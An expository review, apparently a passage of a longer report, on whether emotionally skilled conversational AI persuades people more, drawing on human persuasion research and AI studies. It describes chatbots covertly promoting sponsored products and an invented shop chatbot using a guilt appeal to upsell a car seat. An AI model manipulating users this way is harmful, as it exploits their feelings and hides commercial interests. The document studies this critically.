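# Measuring how emotionally skilled conversational AI changes beliefs and choices

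## What emotional skill and persuasion mean for a conversational AI

A conversational AI is a computer system that converses with people in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. People use these systems for information, shopping, advice and emotional support, and researchers measure them in two separate ways. Some test how well a system reads and responds to emotion, which gives its emotional skill score. Others measure its persuasive effect, the average change in a belief, attitude or choice that a conversation with it causes. The terms in both kinds of research come largely from human psychology, and people use several of them interchangeably in everyday speech.

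In an invented example, a woman expecting her first child asks a shop's chatbot which of two car seats to buy. She has already asked about side impacts twice, and she mentions that she reads accident reports at night. The chatbot says the choice seems to be weighing on her, asks which car she drives, and explains how each seat fits it. It congratulates her on the baby. Then it recommends the more expensive seat and adds that she would never forgive herself if something happened and she had saved forty pounds. She buys that seat and later tells a friend that the chatbot really understood her.

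Emotional skill is the ability to recognise, understand and respond fittingly to another's emotions. The chatbot showed some of this skill when it treated a repeated question as a sign of worry rather than a request for the same facts. For a machine, the term describes only behaviour and does not imply that it feels anything. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *AttuneBench*, where they look for observable behaviour such as tracking a user's mood from turn to turn and adjusting tone and guidance to suit. "Empathy" is a less useful word here because psychologists may mean different things by it, including understanding, emotional sharing, compassion, validation and helping someone feel heard (Association for Psychological Science, *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*), and a machine might manage some of these but not others.

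The remark about never forgiving herself is an emotional appeal, message content that aims to persuade by arousing a feeling such as fear, guilt, anger or hope. An emotional appeal doesn't require emotional skill, since even a printed poster can carry one. The presence of emotional wording also doesn't show that the wording persuaded anyone. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book, most of them with a chatbot's help, and secretly marked a random fifth of the products as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to push the sponsored titles, it used superlatives and emotional language in its descriptions of those titles 96 percentage points more often than in its descriptions of the others. Yet this gap had no significant link with the book people picked. Caveats about the competing books, and flat descriptions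 of them, predicted the choice better. Emotional language may still have had an effect, but nearly every conversation contained it, which would have made an effect hard to detect.

Warmth is a friendly, caring manner of speaking. A chatbot that brightly congratulated a customer returning a car seat after a bereavement would be showing warmth without emotional skill. A terse reply that went straight to the crash-test result a customer was afraid to ask about would be skilled but not very warm. In people, the two are only loosely related. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.25 between emotional intelligence and agreeableness, the standard personality trait closest to warmth, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation.

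The shopper's feeling that the chatbot understood her can change even when the skill in its replies does not. *AI can help people feel heard* reports an experiment in which AI-generated messages made recipients feel more heard (understood, validated and valued) than human messages did, but an AI label weakened the effect. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) describe another experiment in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Everyone received AI-written replies with randomly assigned labels, and people rated the replies as more empathetic when the label named a human author.

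### The four branches of emotional intelligence

Psychologists often call emotional skill "emotional intelligence". Lubrano and colleagues based their test of it on the well-known four-branch model that Mayer and Salovey set out in 1997. The first branch, perceiving emotion, means recognising feelings from a face, a voice, wording or behaviour, and telling honest displays from false ones. The second is using emotion to help thought. For example, Mayer and colleagues mention knowing that detailed work often goes better in a sad mood and creative work in a happy one. The third, understanding emotion, covers naming feelings, tracing their causes and predicting how they will change. The fourth is managing emotions, both one's own and other people's.

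The managing branch is the one that leads to persuasion. Mayer and colleagues include in it the ability to manage other people's emotions "to achieve a desired outcome", and they do not specify who must desire the outcome. The branch therefore covers both a nurse who calms a patient before an injection and a salesman who increases a customer's dread.

The branches classify problems, and the mind's abilities do not seem to divide the same way. Scores on Mayer, Salovey and Caruso's test group into one to three underlying abilities, and Mayer and colleagues concede that using emotion does not emerge as a separate one. Lubrano and colleagues adapt the branches further to test machines. They test perceiving by having an AI model tag shifts in a user's mood, understanding by having it estimate the user's mood ratings, and managing by having it draft replies and predict which ones the user will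 prefer. For using emotion to help thought, which in people means drawing on their own moods, they substitute yes-or-no judgements about how a chatbot behaved. Those judgements are useful, but it is a stretch to call them the same branch.

### Belief, attitude, intention and behaviour

A persuader may change beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, and these need separating too. Albarracín, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Attitudes, Motivation, and Persuasion*, define a belief as a person's estimate of how likely one thing is to go with another, for example how likely the more expensive seat is to protect better in a side impact. An attitude is an evaluation, such as how much the shopper favours that seat. An intention is a willingness to act, and behaviour is the act itself.

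These usually agree, but they can easily differ. The shopper may believe the seat is safer, like it, and decide to order it that evening, then forget when the phone rings. Or she may doubt that it is any safer and buy it anyway, just to stop worrying.

Albarracín and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.52 between attitudes and behaviour. In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) cite an average of 0.53 between intentions and later behaviour, from reviews that covered 422 studies. These correlations are large for psychology, but they describe how people differ from one another, not what happens when someone's mind is changed. Sheeran and Webb report that when experiments produced a medium-to-large change in intentions, behaviour changed by only a small-to-medium amount. Most of the gap comes from people who intend to act and don't. One reason is that people forget. In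 one experiment, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% did when something else divided their attention.

Feelings also matter at this stage. Intentions based on feelings about an action predict behaviour better than those based on thoughts about its consequences, and people who expect to regret not acting are more likely to follow through. The chatbot's line about never forgiving herself invokes that kind of regret, so it might affect whether she buys even if she learns nothing about car seats from it.

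### Careful thought and surface cues

The elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo set out in 1986, explains attitude change by how much a person thinks about the merits of an issue, which it calls "elaboration". People who are motivated and able to think take the "central route" and weigh the arguments. People who are distracted or indifferent take the "peripheral route" and rely on surface cues, such as an attractive speaker or a pleasant mood. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and attitudes formed with more thought tend to last longer and influence behavior more.

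Petty and Briñol (2015), in *Emotion and persuasion*, show that emotion can affect judgment both as a surface cue and through careful thought. When people think little, they judge whatever is nearby by how they feel. For example, a customer made queasy by a disorienting bank lobby reports a low opinion of the bank. With time to reflect, the same customer may dismiss the queasiness as irrelevant. But careful thinkers also treat some feelings as evidence, as when fear of a disease counts as a reason to take an effective precaution. A mood they don't notice can influence which thoughts come to mind, and a feeling that arises after they finish thinking can raise or lower their confidence in their conclusions. Emotion can also change how much people think, if nothing else has already determined that.

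In a 1993 experiment, Petty and three co-authors placed an advertisement for a pen inside either a funny or a neutral television programme. They gave some viewers a reason to pay attention to the advertisement by telling them they would later choose a pen as a free gift. They told the rest they would choose coffee. The funny programme made both groups like the pen more. It prompted more favourable thoughts about the pen among viewers with a reason to pay attention, which increased their liking, but raised the other viewers' liking directly. The researchers could not have distinguished these two processes using a before-and-after rating.

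Albarracin and Wyer (2021) found that distraction can reverse the order in which people form beliefs and attitudes. Across three experiments, people who could concentrate on a message first judged how likely and how desirable each consequence was, then formed an attitude, then an intention, then a decision. Distracted people were more likely to base their attitude on how they felt at that moment, and the attitude then shaped their estimates of likelihood. For example, a tired shopper may believe the more expensive seat is safer because she already likes it.

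### Where persuasion shades into manipulation

In research on AI, persuasion means using communication to try to change what another person believes, favours or does. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example by deceit or by playing on a vulnerability. Much persuasion is not manipulation, but philosophers have struggled to define the boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough families, which differ on whether the car seat example counts as manipulation.

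If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, the clearest cases are hidden ones. The remark about forgiveness is hardly hidden, so it doesn't count as manipulation under this definition unless the shop is concealing an interest in selling the more expensive seat. People can fail to notice such interests. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to promote books covertly, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored title, and participants' average accuracy at naming the promoted books was 9.5%. The definition has trouble with guilt trips and nagging, which people commonly count as manipulation even though they work openly.

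Another view is that manipulation is trickery, which induces a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. On this view, the chatbot's remark is manipulative if both seats perform equally well, because the facts do not support the fear it causes, but some fear is appropriate if the cheaper seat does badly in side impacts. On a pressure account, the remark is suspect even if the more expensive seat is safer, because it makes saying no emotionally harder.

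Emotion makes it hard to define manipulation with a simple rule. Graphic pictures of what smoking does, or a request to imagine oneself in another's place, persuade partly through feeling, and it would be odd to call them all manipulative. Widening "reason" to include emotion leaves the original problem of deciding which emotional appeals are reasonable. Defenders of the trickery view also disagree about whether the emotion must actually be inappropriate or the persuader must only believe it is. The second version is hard to apply to a language model, since it is hard to establish what a model believes, if it believes anything. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter on the philosophical literature, suggests that there may be no definition that captures manipulation. The working definition above counts either deceit or the exploitation of weakness as manipulation, which is usable but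 doesn't explain what the two have in common.

### What a randomised experiment can show

A shopper who buys a more expensive seat after talking to a chatbot might have bought it anyway. Counting sales after chatbot conversations would not show whether the chatbot influenced them, because people who consult a chatbot may differ from people who don't. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to different conversations at random.

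Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two randomized experiments. Some people had a conversation in which an AI model tried to get them to sign a real petition. The others, the control group, talked with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. With random assignment, only chance can make the groups differ in age, politics, generosity or mood, and with thousands of people those differences mostly even out. Any sizeable difference in signing is therefore due to the conversation. In the first experiment, people in the persuasion group were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign, or about thirteen extra signatures for every hundred people. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

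Each of these is an average effect. We can't tell from it who the thirteen are, and most people could have not changed at all while a few changed in the opposite direction. The effect also comes from the whole conversation, including its facts, tone and appeals. To measure what emotional skill contributes, an experimenter has to vary it and keep everything else as constant as possible.

### From test score to choice

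If a system with a high emotional skill score is more persuasive because it understands its users, the score must be reflected in its behaviour in conversation, that behaviour must affect the user's perception, that perception must change the user's beliefs, and those beliefs must change the user's choices. Each of these four steps needs its own evidence.

Mayer and colleagues note that intelligence tests measure people's potential better than their everyday conduct, and predict any single act weakly. A chatbot's test scores may be a similarly weak guide to its behaviour. A single score can also hide differences between a model's skills. Lubrano and colleagues found that AI models' rankings on recognising emotion, classifying behaviour, predicting preferences and writing good replies were largely independent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came first of eleven models at predicting which reply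 a user would prefer, but last at predicting users' yes-or-no answers about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. Only eleven people supplied the conversations, so the exact order may not hold for other users.

The user then has to recognise the behaviour as skilful and be willing to receive it. In Wenger and colleagues' four studies, participants chose human support more often than AI support, but when they did choose the AI, they rated its replies as better at making them feel heard. Changing a belief is a further step. A shopper can feel thoroughly understood and still think the seat is overpriced, so a rapport rating can't show whether she changed her mind.

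Hackenburg and colleagues compared fifteen versions of their persuasive conversation and found almost no correlation (0.05) between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. With only fifteen versions, the true correlation could still be moderate, whether positive or negative. Still, the conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and increased signing mostly among those who already did.

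An emotional skill test score may predict choices only weakly, even if each step between them shows a reasonable correlation. Suppose each of the four correlations were 0.5, and each factor influenced only the next. The correlation between test score and choice would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. But influence can also skip steps. A remark about guilt may lead someone to buy a car seat without changing any of their beliefs about car seats, and a system with a poor emotional skill score can make that remark as easily as one with a good score.

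## What research on human communication found about emotion and persuasion

Psychologists have tested emotional appeals for more than sixty years, mostly with leaflets, films and advertisements. Fewer researchers have studied whether people who listen well or read feelings well are better at changing minds. A chatbot could try either approach, for example by writing a frightening sentence or by asking a user what she is afraid of.

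Most of the evidence on appeals comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Because the studies use different scales, researchers first convert each result to a standardised mean difference, written d. d is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. If d is 0.29 and scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw a message score above the average of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

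### Emotional appeals against factual ones

*The Influence of Affective and Cognitive Appeals on Persuasion Outcomes* (Ng, See and Cheung, 2025) combined 133 samples from 22 countries, totalling 29,338 people. Each participant saw either an affective appeal, aimed at feelings, or a cognitive appeal, aimed at beliefs. An affective appeal might pair a product with a smiling face or the word "optimism!", while a cognitive one might list its benefits or show a scientific diagram. The affective appeals were slightly more persuasive, by 0.105 (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.176), across a mixture of attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

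Either emotional or cognitive appeals could plausibly have been more persuasive. Feelings come to mind quickly, and people may mistake the ease of taking in an emotional message for agreement with it. But people whose opinions rest on feeling may be better at arguing against emotional messages. Earlier experiments had also found that emotional appeals work better on people who generally go by their emotions, and cognitive appeals on people who go by their beliefs, so the two effects could cancel out in a mixed audience.

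The effects also vary widely around the average. Ng and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a similar new study could plausibly fall between −0.655, which would clearly favor the factual appeal, and 0.865, which would strongly favor the emotional one. Based on their figures, the standard deviation of true effects between studies is about 0.38. If those effects follow a bell curve, the factual appeal would work better in roughly 39% of cases. Knowing only that a message is emotional is therefore little help in predicting whether it will beat a factual one.

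Culture accounts for some of this variation. Ng and colleagues scored each country on individualism, the degree to which people see themselves as separate from others rather than defined by their relationships. Affective appeals had an advantage of 0.193 in the more collectivist countries. In the more individualist ones the difference was −0.033, close to zero, although the researchers had expected factual appeals to work better there. They suggest that people in collectivist societies more readily take on other people's emotions. This explanation is only a guess, since countries differ in many other ways, and the team included only studies published in English, many of them from the United States.

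### Fear appeals

Researchers have studied fear more than any other emotional appeal. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. People who saw the more frightening message moved further towards its recommendation than the comparison groups did, by an average of 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35) across attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

How a message described the threat made some difference. A message can stress severity, meaning how bad the harm would be, susceptibility, meaning a person's own likelihood of harm, or both. For example, one message told women that one in fourteen would develop breast cancer, and a stronger version stressed susceptibility by adding that the reader ran that risk too. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility had an average effect of 0.39, against 0.12 for messages that stressed neither, and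 the smaller figure could be due to chance.

Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended ongoing ones, such as exercising (0.43 versus 0.21). They worked slightly better on women, with the effect rising by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points more women in a sample.

Raising fear from moderate to high did not reliably make messages more persuasive. An old theory held that very frightening messages make people turn away, so moderate fear works best, while a rival theory held that more fear always works better. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested both theories with 21 samples from experiments that used at least three levels of fear. The difference in persuasion between high and moderate fear was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This result supports neither theory, but the interval is wide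 enough that either could still be partly right.

### From threat to action or avoidance

Ronald Rogers proposed protection motivation theory in 1975 and revised it in 1983. According to the theory, a person facing a danger judges both the threat and how to cope with it. Suppose a gardener has torn her hand on an old fence, and a leaflet at the chemist's warns her about tetanus. To judge the threat, she considers how bad tetanus would be and how likely she is to get it, and weighs that against what she gains by doing nothing, such as an uninterrupted afternoon.

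She also considers whether a vaccination would protect her, which psychologists call response efficacy, and whether she could manage to get one, which they call self-efficacy. She weighs these against the drawbacks, perhaps a long wait and a sore arm. Her motivation to protect herself is strongest when the danger looks serious and the remedy looks good. In Rogers's first version, severity, likelihood and response efficacy were multiplied together, so a zero for any one of them meant no motivation. A gardener who thought tetanus deadly and likely but the vaccine useless would therefore not get vaccinated.

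Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, puts these judgements in order and also explains how a message can fail. The gardener first judges the threat. If she decides that a torn hand is nothing to worry about, she feels no fear and ignores the leaflet, however strong its case for the vaccine. If the danger seems real, fear prompts her to consider what she can do.

What the gardener does next depends on efficacy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, quote a tetanus message that called vaccination "the single most efficacious measure" against the disease. If she believes this and knows of a clinic that will see her that afternoon, she deals with the danger by going there to get vaccinated, which Witte calls danger control.

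But she may doubt that the vaccine works, or be too afraid of needles to go to the clinic. She then sees no way to reduce the danger, so she reduces her fear instead. She might put the leaflet down, decide that such leaflets always exaggerate, or get annoyed with whoever wrote it. This is fear control, and turning away from the message is called defensive avoidance. A more frightening leaflet would then only give her more reason to avoid the subject.

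### Whether a threat needs a remedy

Both theories predict an interaction, meaning that the effect of the threat depends on efficacy. A proper test needs four leaflets: a frightening one and a mild one, each with and without the assurance that vaccination works and is easy to get. The frightening leaflet should have a larger advantage over the mild one when both contain the assurance than when neither does. A stronger version predicts that, without the assurance, the frightening leaflet will do worse than the mild one, because frightening people without offering a remedy backfires.

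In 2009 Ordoñana and three co-authors tested a tetanus message with and without efficacy information. Tannenbaum and colleagues list effect sizes of 0.52 and 0.59 for the two versions. Each figure comes from fewer than fifty people, so the difference between them is not meaningful, but the results do not show the predicted pattern.

The results of other experiments differ sharply. Wong and Cappella (2009) gave smokers messages about quitting and found that A was 0.81 and B was −0.01, each based on nearly 280 people. These results are close to what the theories predict. In Wurtele and Maddux's 1987 experiment on exercise, threat had an effect of 1.22 when the message included both kinds of efficacy information and 1.42 when it included neither, each based on 40 people.

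Across their samples, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for fear appeals that included an efficacy statement and 0.21 for those that didn't. Efficacy statements therefore seem to help, but fear appeals still worked on average without them, which counts against the stronger version of the prediction. However, this comparison is mostly between different studies, so the messages with efficacy statements may also have covered easier topics or been better written.

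Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, were much stricter, accepting only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. Threat had an effect only when efficacy was high (0.31), and efficacy had an effect only when threat was high (0.71). This is the best support for the predicted interaction, but six experiments are few for a theory that health campaigns have relied on for decades. An earlier meta-analysis by de Hoog and colleagues (2007) found interactions of only 0.09 to 0.14 between response efficacy and the two parts of threat, none statistically significant.

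Bigsby and Albarracín combined 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people to test which kind of efficacy mattered, looking only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended action worked and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it worked. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with such information, 0.31 without). This is hard to reconcile with the theories, which treat both kinds of efficacy as important.

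The role of self-efficacy, people's belief that they can do what a message recommends, is uncertain, though. Bigsby and Albarracín found just one experiment, by Wurtele and Maddux, that varied information about self-efficacy separately from information about response efficacy (whether the recommended action works) and measured intentions or behaviour. A message can also tell people that getting vaccinated is easy without convincing them. In a 2014 meta-analysis of attempts to raise people's sense of risk, Sheeran and colleagues found an effect size of 0.98 on intentions and behaviour when the intervention had raised both kinds of perceived efficacy (seven studies), and 0.38 when it had raised only response efficacy (eight studies).

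Fear appeals did not reliably backfire even when they included discouraging information. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the message cast doubt on the recommended action, for example by saying that people can catch HIV while using a condom. The average effect was still positive, at 0.23. Some people surely respond with defensive avoidance, but these studies do not show that this outweighs the effect on everyone else.

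### Guilt, regret and stories

Guilt appeals have a smaller average effect than fear appeals. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *When guilt works*, estimated it at 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28), using a version of d that corrects for small samples. The effect varied with how responsible people were for the harm, whether they could have controlled its cause, how close they were to the victim, and whether the message recommended a way to make amends. Recommending a way to make amends resembles response efficacy because it gives people something to do about the unpleasant feeling.

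An emotional appeal may also cause an unintended emotion, such as anger. Psychologists use the term "reactance" for the urge to push back against a message that seems to threaten one's freedom to choose, and they usually measure it through anger and negative thoughts. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports that angrier people were less persuaded (a correlation of −0.23 across 42 results), as were people with more negative thoughts (−0.18). These correlations don't prove that anger caused the resistance, because people who already disagree with a message may be the ones who get angry at it. Still, a customer might be less likely to buy the car seat if she resents a chatbot's remark that she would never forgive herself.

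Anticipated regret is regret that people expect to feel later, whereas guilt appeals usually concern a harm that people have caused or allowed. Much of the evidence on anticipated regret is correlational, including the link Sheeran and Webb reported between anticipated regret and following through on intentions. For example, someone who cares a lot about child safety will probably expect more regret and also be more likely to buy a good child seat, whether or not anyone tries to persuade them. A randomised experiment is needed to show that talking about regret changes what people do.

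Stories are harder to classify because they can change feelings and beliefs together, so Ng and colleagues left them out of their comparison. Readers absorbed in a story may argue with it less, identify with its characters, or later misremember its events as real. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (2025) reviewed 17 meta-analyses published between 1997 and 2023. The most useful evidence on stories in two-person conversations comes from political canvassing.

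### Emotional words and felt emotion

An emotional message may not make its reader feel the emotion. Tannenbaum and colleagues specified that they studied "depicted fear", a property of the message, rather than the fear people felt. Only 71 of their 248 samples included a measure of felt fear. In those, the frightening messages raised felt fear by 1.00, a large effect, while the average persuasive effect was only 0.30.

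The messages did frighten people in the studies that checked, but this does not show that fear persuaded them. A photograph of a diseased lung may also disgust people, or inform them that smoking is more dangerous than they had thought. Tannenbaum and colleagues note that researchers often assumed fear was responsible without testing whether it was.

The same problem affects comparisons of affective with cognitive appeals. A smiling face counts as an affective appeal even if it doesn't cheer anyone up, and factual information, such as a worrying test result, can also arouse strong feelings. To separate the effects of feeling and information, researchers need a design like Petty's pen experiment, in which the funny programme put viewers in a good mood but contained no information about the pen.

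The distinction between emotional words and felt emotion matters especially for text from a language model, because software can count emotional words far more easily than anyone can measure a feeling. Such a count would have made Salvi and colleagues' bookselling chatbots look like skilful emotional persuaders, even though their emotional language had no detectable link to what people picked.

### Publication bias and stated intentions

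Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so a meta-analysis of published work can overstate the average. Researchers check for this by seeing whether small studies report unusually large effects, since small studies that find little or no effect are the easiest to leave unpublished. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that small and large samples gave similar results on average, although only 9% of their articles were unpublished. Ng and colleagues included 14 dissertations and found no difference between them and published articles.

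These checks are reassuring but weak. Ng and colleagues warn that such tests perform poorly when effects are small and vary a lot, as theirs do. Many of the fear studies also had very few participants, which makes their results erratic. One with 72 participants reported an effect of 3.01, while several others found effects below −1. Bigsby and Albarracín ran several versions of a test for bias, and one indicated possible bias, but correcting for it hardly changed their estimate. Their average effect of about 0.3 matches that of Tannenbaum and colleagues, but this is not independent confirmation because the two meta-analyses share many studies and an author.

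Another weakness is that many experiments measure only what people say they will do. In the fear research, 194 of the 244 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues sorted by timing had an outcome measured on the same day as the message. A person who has just watched a film about tooth decay may sincerely intend to floss every night, but Sheeran and Webb showed that behaviour changes less than intentions do.

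The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Peters and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect on behaviour of 0.11 across eight results, which was not statistically significant. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' larger collection, messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility changed behaviour by between 0.24 and 0.63, and intentions by between 0.23 and 0.47. The difference may come from looser inclusion criteria, the kinds of behaviour studied, or chance. These results don't justify concluding that fear changes only what people say, but an average across attitudes, intentions and behaviour isn't a reliable forecast of what people will do.

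### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a political volunteer has a long conversation with a voter, asks about the voter's views and experiences without judgement, and exchanges personal stories. It is one of the few persuasion methods researchers have repeatedly tested in real conversations, with follow-up months later. Broockman and Kalla (2016) tested it in an experiment with 501 people in South Florida. Canvassers told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell, with an effect of 0.16 across the follow-up surveys.

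That conversation had many components, and Kalla and Broockman (2019) tried to separate some of them in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. Their first experiment, about unauthorised immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections. They recruited voters to a seemingly unrelated series of surveys, then randomly assigned 7,870 of them to one of three conversations. Canvassers reached 2,374 people at their doors.

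In the full conversation, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion and told a story about an immigrant the canvasser knew, or about their own life as an immigrant. The canvasser also asked about a time when the voter had needed compassion and someone had shown it. The canvasser then addressed common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. The abbreviated conversation kept these answers and arguments but left out the nonjudgmental exchange of stories. People in the control group talked for about a minute about another topic, such as where they got their news.

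The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 on average, and the change in policy views was still detectable three to six months later. The abbreviated conversation had an effect of 0.02, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On average, voters in the control group strongly supported 29% of the inclusive policies they were asked about, compared with 33% in the full conversation group. These averages include people who came to the door but declined to talk. Among those who talked, the estimated effect of the full conversation was 0.12.

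The canvassing effect of 0.08 can't be fairly compared with the 0.29 for fear appeals. Many of the fear studies asked students about health soon after a message, while the canvassers tried to change views on immigration during a heated election campaign, and the canvassing researchers measured the results for months. They also chose their main measures and analyses in advance, which left less room to pick ones that made the effect look larger.

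The full conversation lasted about 11 minutes, compared with 5 for the other, so the extra time might have helped. Kalla and Broockman think this unlikely, because longer conversations were not more effective in their second experiment. That experiment, on attitudes towards transgender people, compared two kinds of conversation. One used only other people's stories, shown on video, while in the other, canvassers and voters also told their own. Both had an effect of 0.08. A third experiment, conducted by phone, produced an effect of 0.04.

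The video result suggests that voters don't need to tell their own stories and that canvassers don't need to have lived the stories they share. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguishes three narrative strategies that earlier canvassing studies had combined. Its evidence supports "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone from another group. These studies don't yet separate the effect of the story from the effect of the teller's manner. In the immigration experiment, the full conversation included both stories and nonjudgmental listening, and the abbreviated one omitted both.

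### What listening adds

High-quality listening is the part of deep canvassing that most resembles emotional skill. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener* divides it into attention, shown through eye contact and nodding; comprehension, shown by asking open questions and summarising what the speaker said; and positive intention, shown through a gentle tone and by thanking the speaker for sharing. A text-only chatbot can't make eye contact or nod, but it can do nearly everything else on this list.

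The expectation that listening would help had a good theory behind it. Kalla and Broockman explain that people often resist persuasion to protect their self-image, because changing their minds means admitting a mistake and may feel like giving in to pressure. A persuader who listens respectfully makes changing their minds less threatening. Laboratory studies had found that such listening makes people less defensive and more open to other views.

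In *Listen for a change?*, professional canvassers talked by video with 1,485 people in the United States about unauthorised immigration, for about ten minutes each. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening, so participants got both, one or neither. The researchers measured attitudes straight afterwards and again five weeks later.

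The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and these changes lasted. Participants noticed the listening, and it made them think better of the canvasser and consider the issue more carefully. But it did not bring their attitudes any closer to the canvasser's position, and the story worked just as well without it. This is an important test of the idea that emotional skill makes a persuader effective, because poor listening cannot explain the result.

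One possible reason is that, according to the elaboration likelihood model, careful thought makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive. Getting people to think harder can therefore increase or reduce persuasion. Another is that people can like and respect someone without adopting their opinion. *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* also treats respect for an opponent as a separate goal from persuading them.

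One experiment on one divisive issue can't establish whether listening makes persuasion more effective in general. Listening might have a larger effect on a shopper who has no firm opinion, or over several meetings. The experiment also varied listening separately from the story, so it did not test how much a persuader gains by using the answers to choose a story. A canvasser who learns that a voter's grandmother was a refugee could choose a different story, and the benefit of listening might come from that choice.

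### Emotional intelligence and sales

It is hard to tell from sales figures whether emotionally skilled people are more persuasive. A company can give its agents an ability test of emotional intelligence, of the kind that Mayer and colleagues developed, and compare the scores with what each agent sells. If the high scorers sell more, it may be because they read customers better. But they may also be more experienced or more intelligent in general, or get better territories because their managers like them.

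Total sales also depend on things other than persuasion. An agent who remembers customers' worries and answers their calls may keep them for years without changing an undecided person's mind. This is a real benefit of emotional skill, but it is not a persuasive effect as defined here.

Randomly assigning customers to agents would remove much of this difficulty. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design for political persuasion. It randomly assigned members of the public to converse with an AI or a human persuader, and estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders. If the persuaders in such an experiment also took an emotional intelligence test, researchers could see whether those who scored well also persuaded well. They would still need to control for general intelligence and experience, but not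 for better territories or loyal customers.

### Predictions for a chatbot

For users in individualist countries, replacing a chatbot's factual appeals with emotional ones should make little difference to persuasion on average. But results vary widely between studies, so choosing appeals to suit each user could have more effect. Emotional skill could increase persuasion in this way if the chatbot correctly judged from a few messages whether a user goes by feelings or evidence, and then used the kind of appeal that tends to suit that user.

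Fear should work best when the chatbot also offers an effective remedy and asks for a one-time action. Selling a car seat meets both conditions, because the seat protects against the danger of a crash and the shopper only has to buy it once. Describing the danger repeatedly and more graphically should add little. Fear should be less effective at getting someone to exercise every week, and it might also be less effective on public issues. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for messages about the environment and society, although topic made no clear difference in Tannenbaum and colleagues' data.

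A chatbot has no life of its own to talk about, but it should still be able to use other people's stories. Voters responded as much to other people's stories on video as they did when they and the canvassers also shared their own. This doesn't show whether voters respond the same way to a story from a machine, but researchers have begun to test that by prompting AI models to use storytelling and deep canvassing.

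Research on human persuaders may be a poor guide to how much an AI's persuasiveness depends on emotional skill. A canvasser has time for only a few arguments, and on doorsteps those arguments had no measurable effect without the stories. A chatbot can produce several hundred words of relevant facts in a moment, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute its advantage over expert humans to this quantity of information. An AI might therefore persuade people very well while showing little skill at listening.

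The listening experiment leads to the most specific prediction. Suppose two chatbots give users the same facts and stories, but one also asks open questions, reflects back what users say and responds kindly to their worries. Users should rate that chatbot as more understanding, but their opinions should change by about the same amount with either one.

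## How the emotional skill of a language model is scored

To study whether emotionally skilled chatbots change more minds, researchers first need to measure that skill. They have built many tests to do so. In the simplest, a model takes a multiple-choice test written for people. In the most elaborate, researchers compare the model's judgements with those of someone who has just finished talking to a chatbot. The tests differ most in whether the standard for a good answer comes from a psychological theory, a few hundred students, another AI model or the user.

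### Emotional intelligence tests written for people

In one item from a test of emotional understanding, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The designers took the right answers from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people judge events. People feel relief when something unpleasant ends, so that answer earns the point.

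Other tests are about choosing what to do in an emotional situation. In one item, a colleague bursts into tears because he is losing his job, but the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes. The options include listening until he calms down, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and promising to talk another day. The answer key follows a theory of conflict management, under which the most accommodating option is sometimes wrong.

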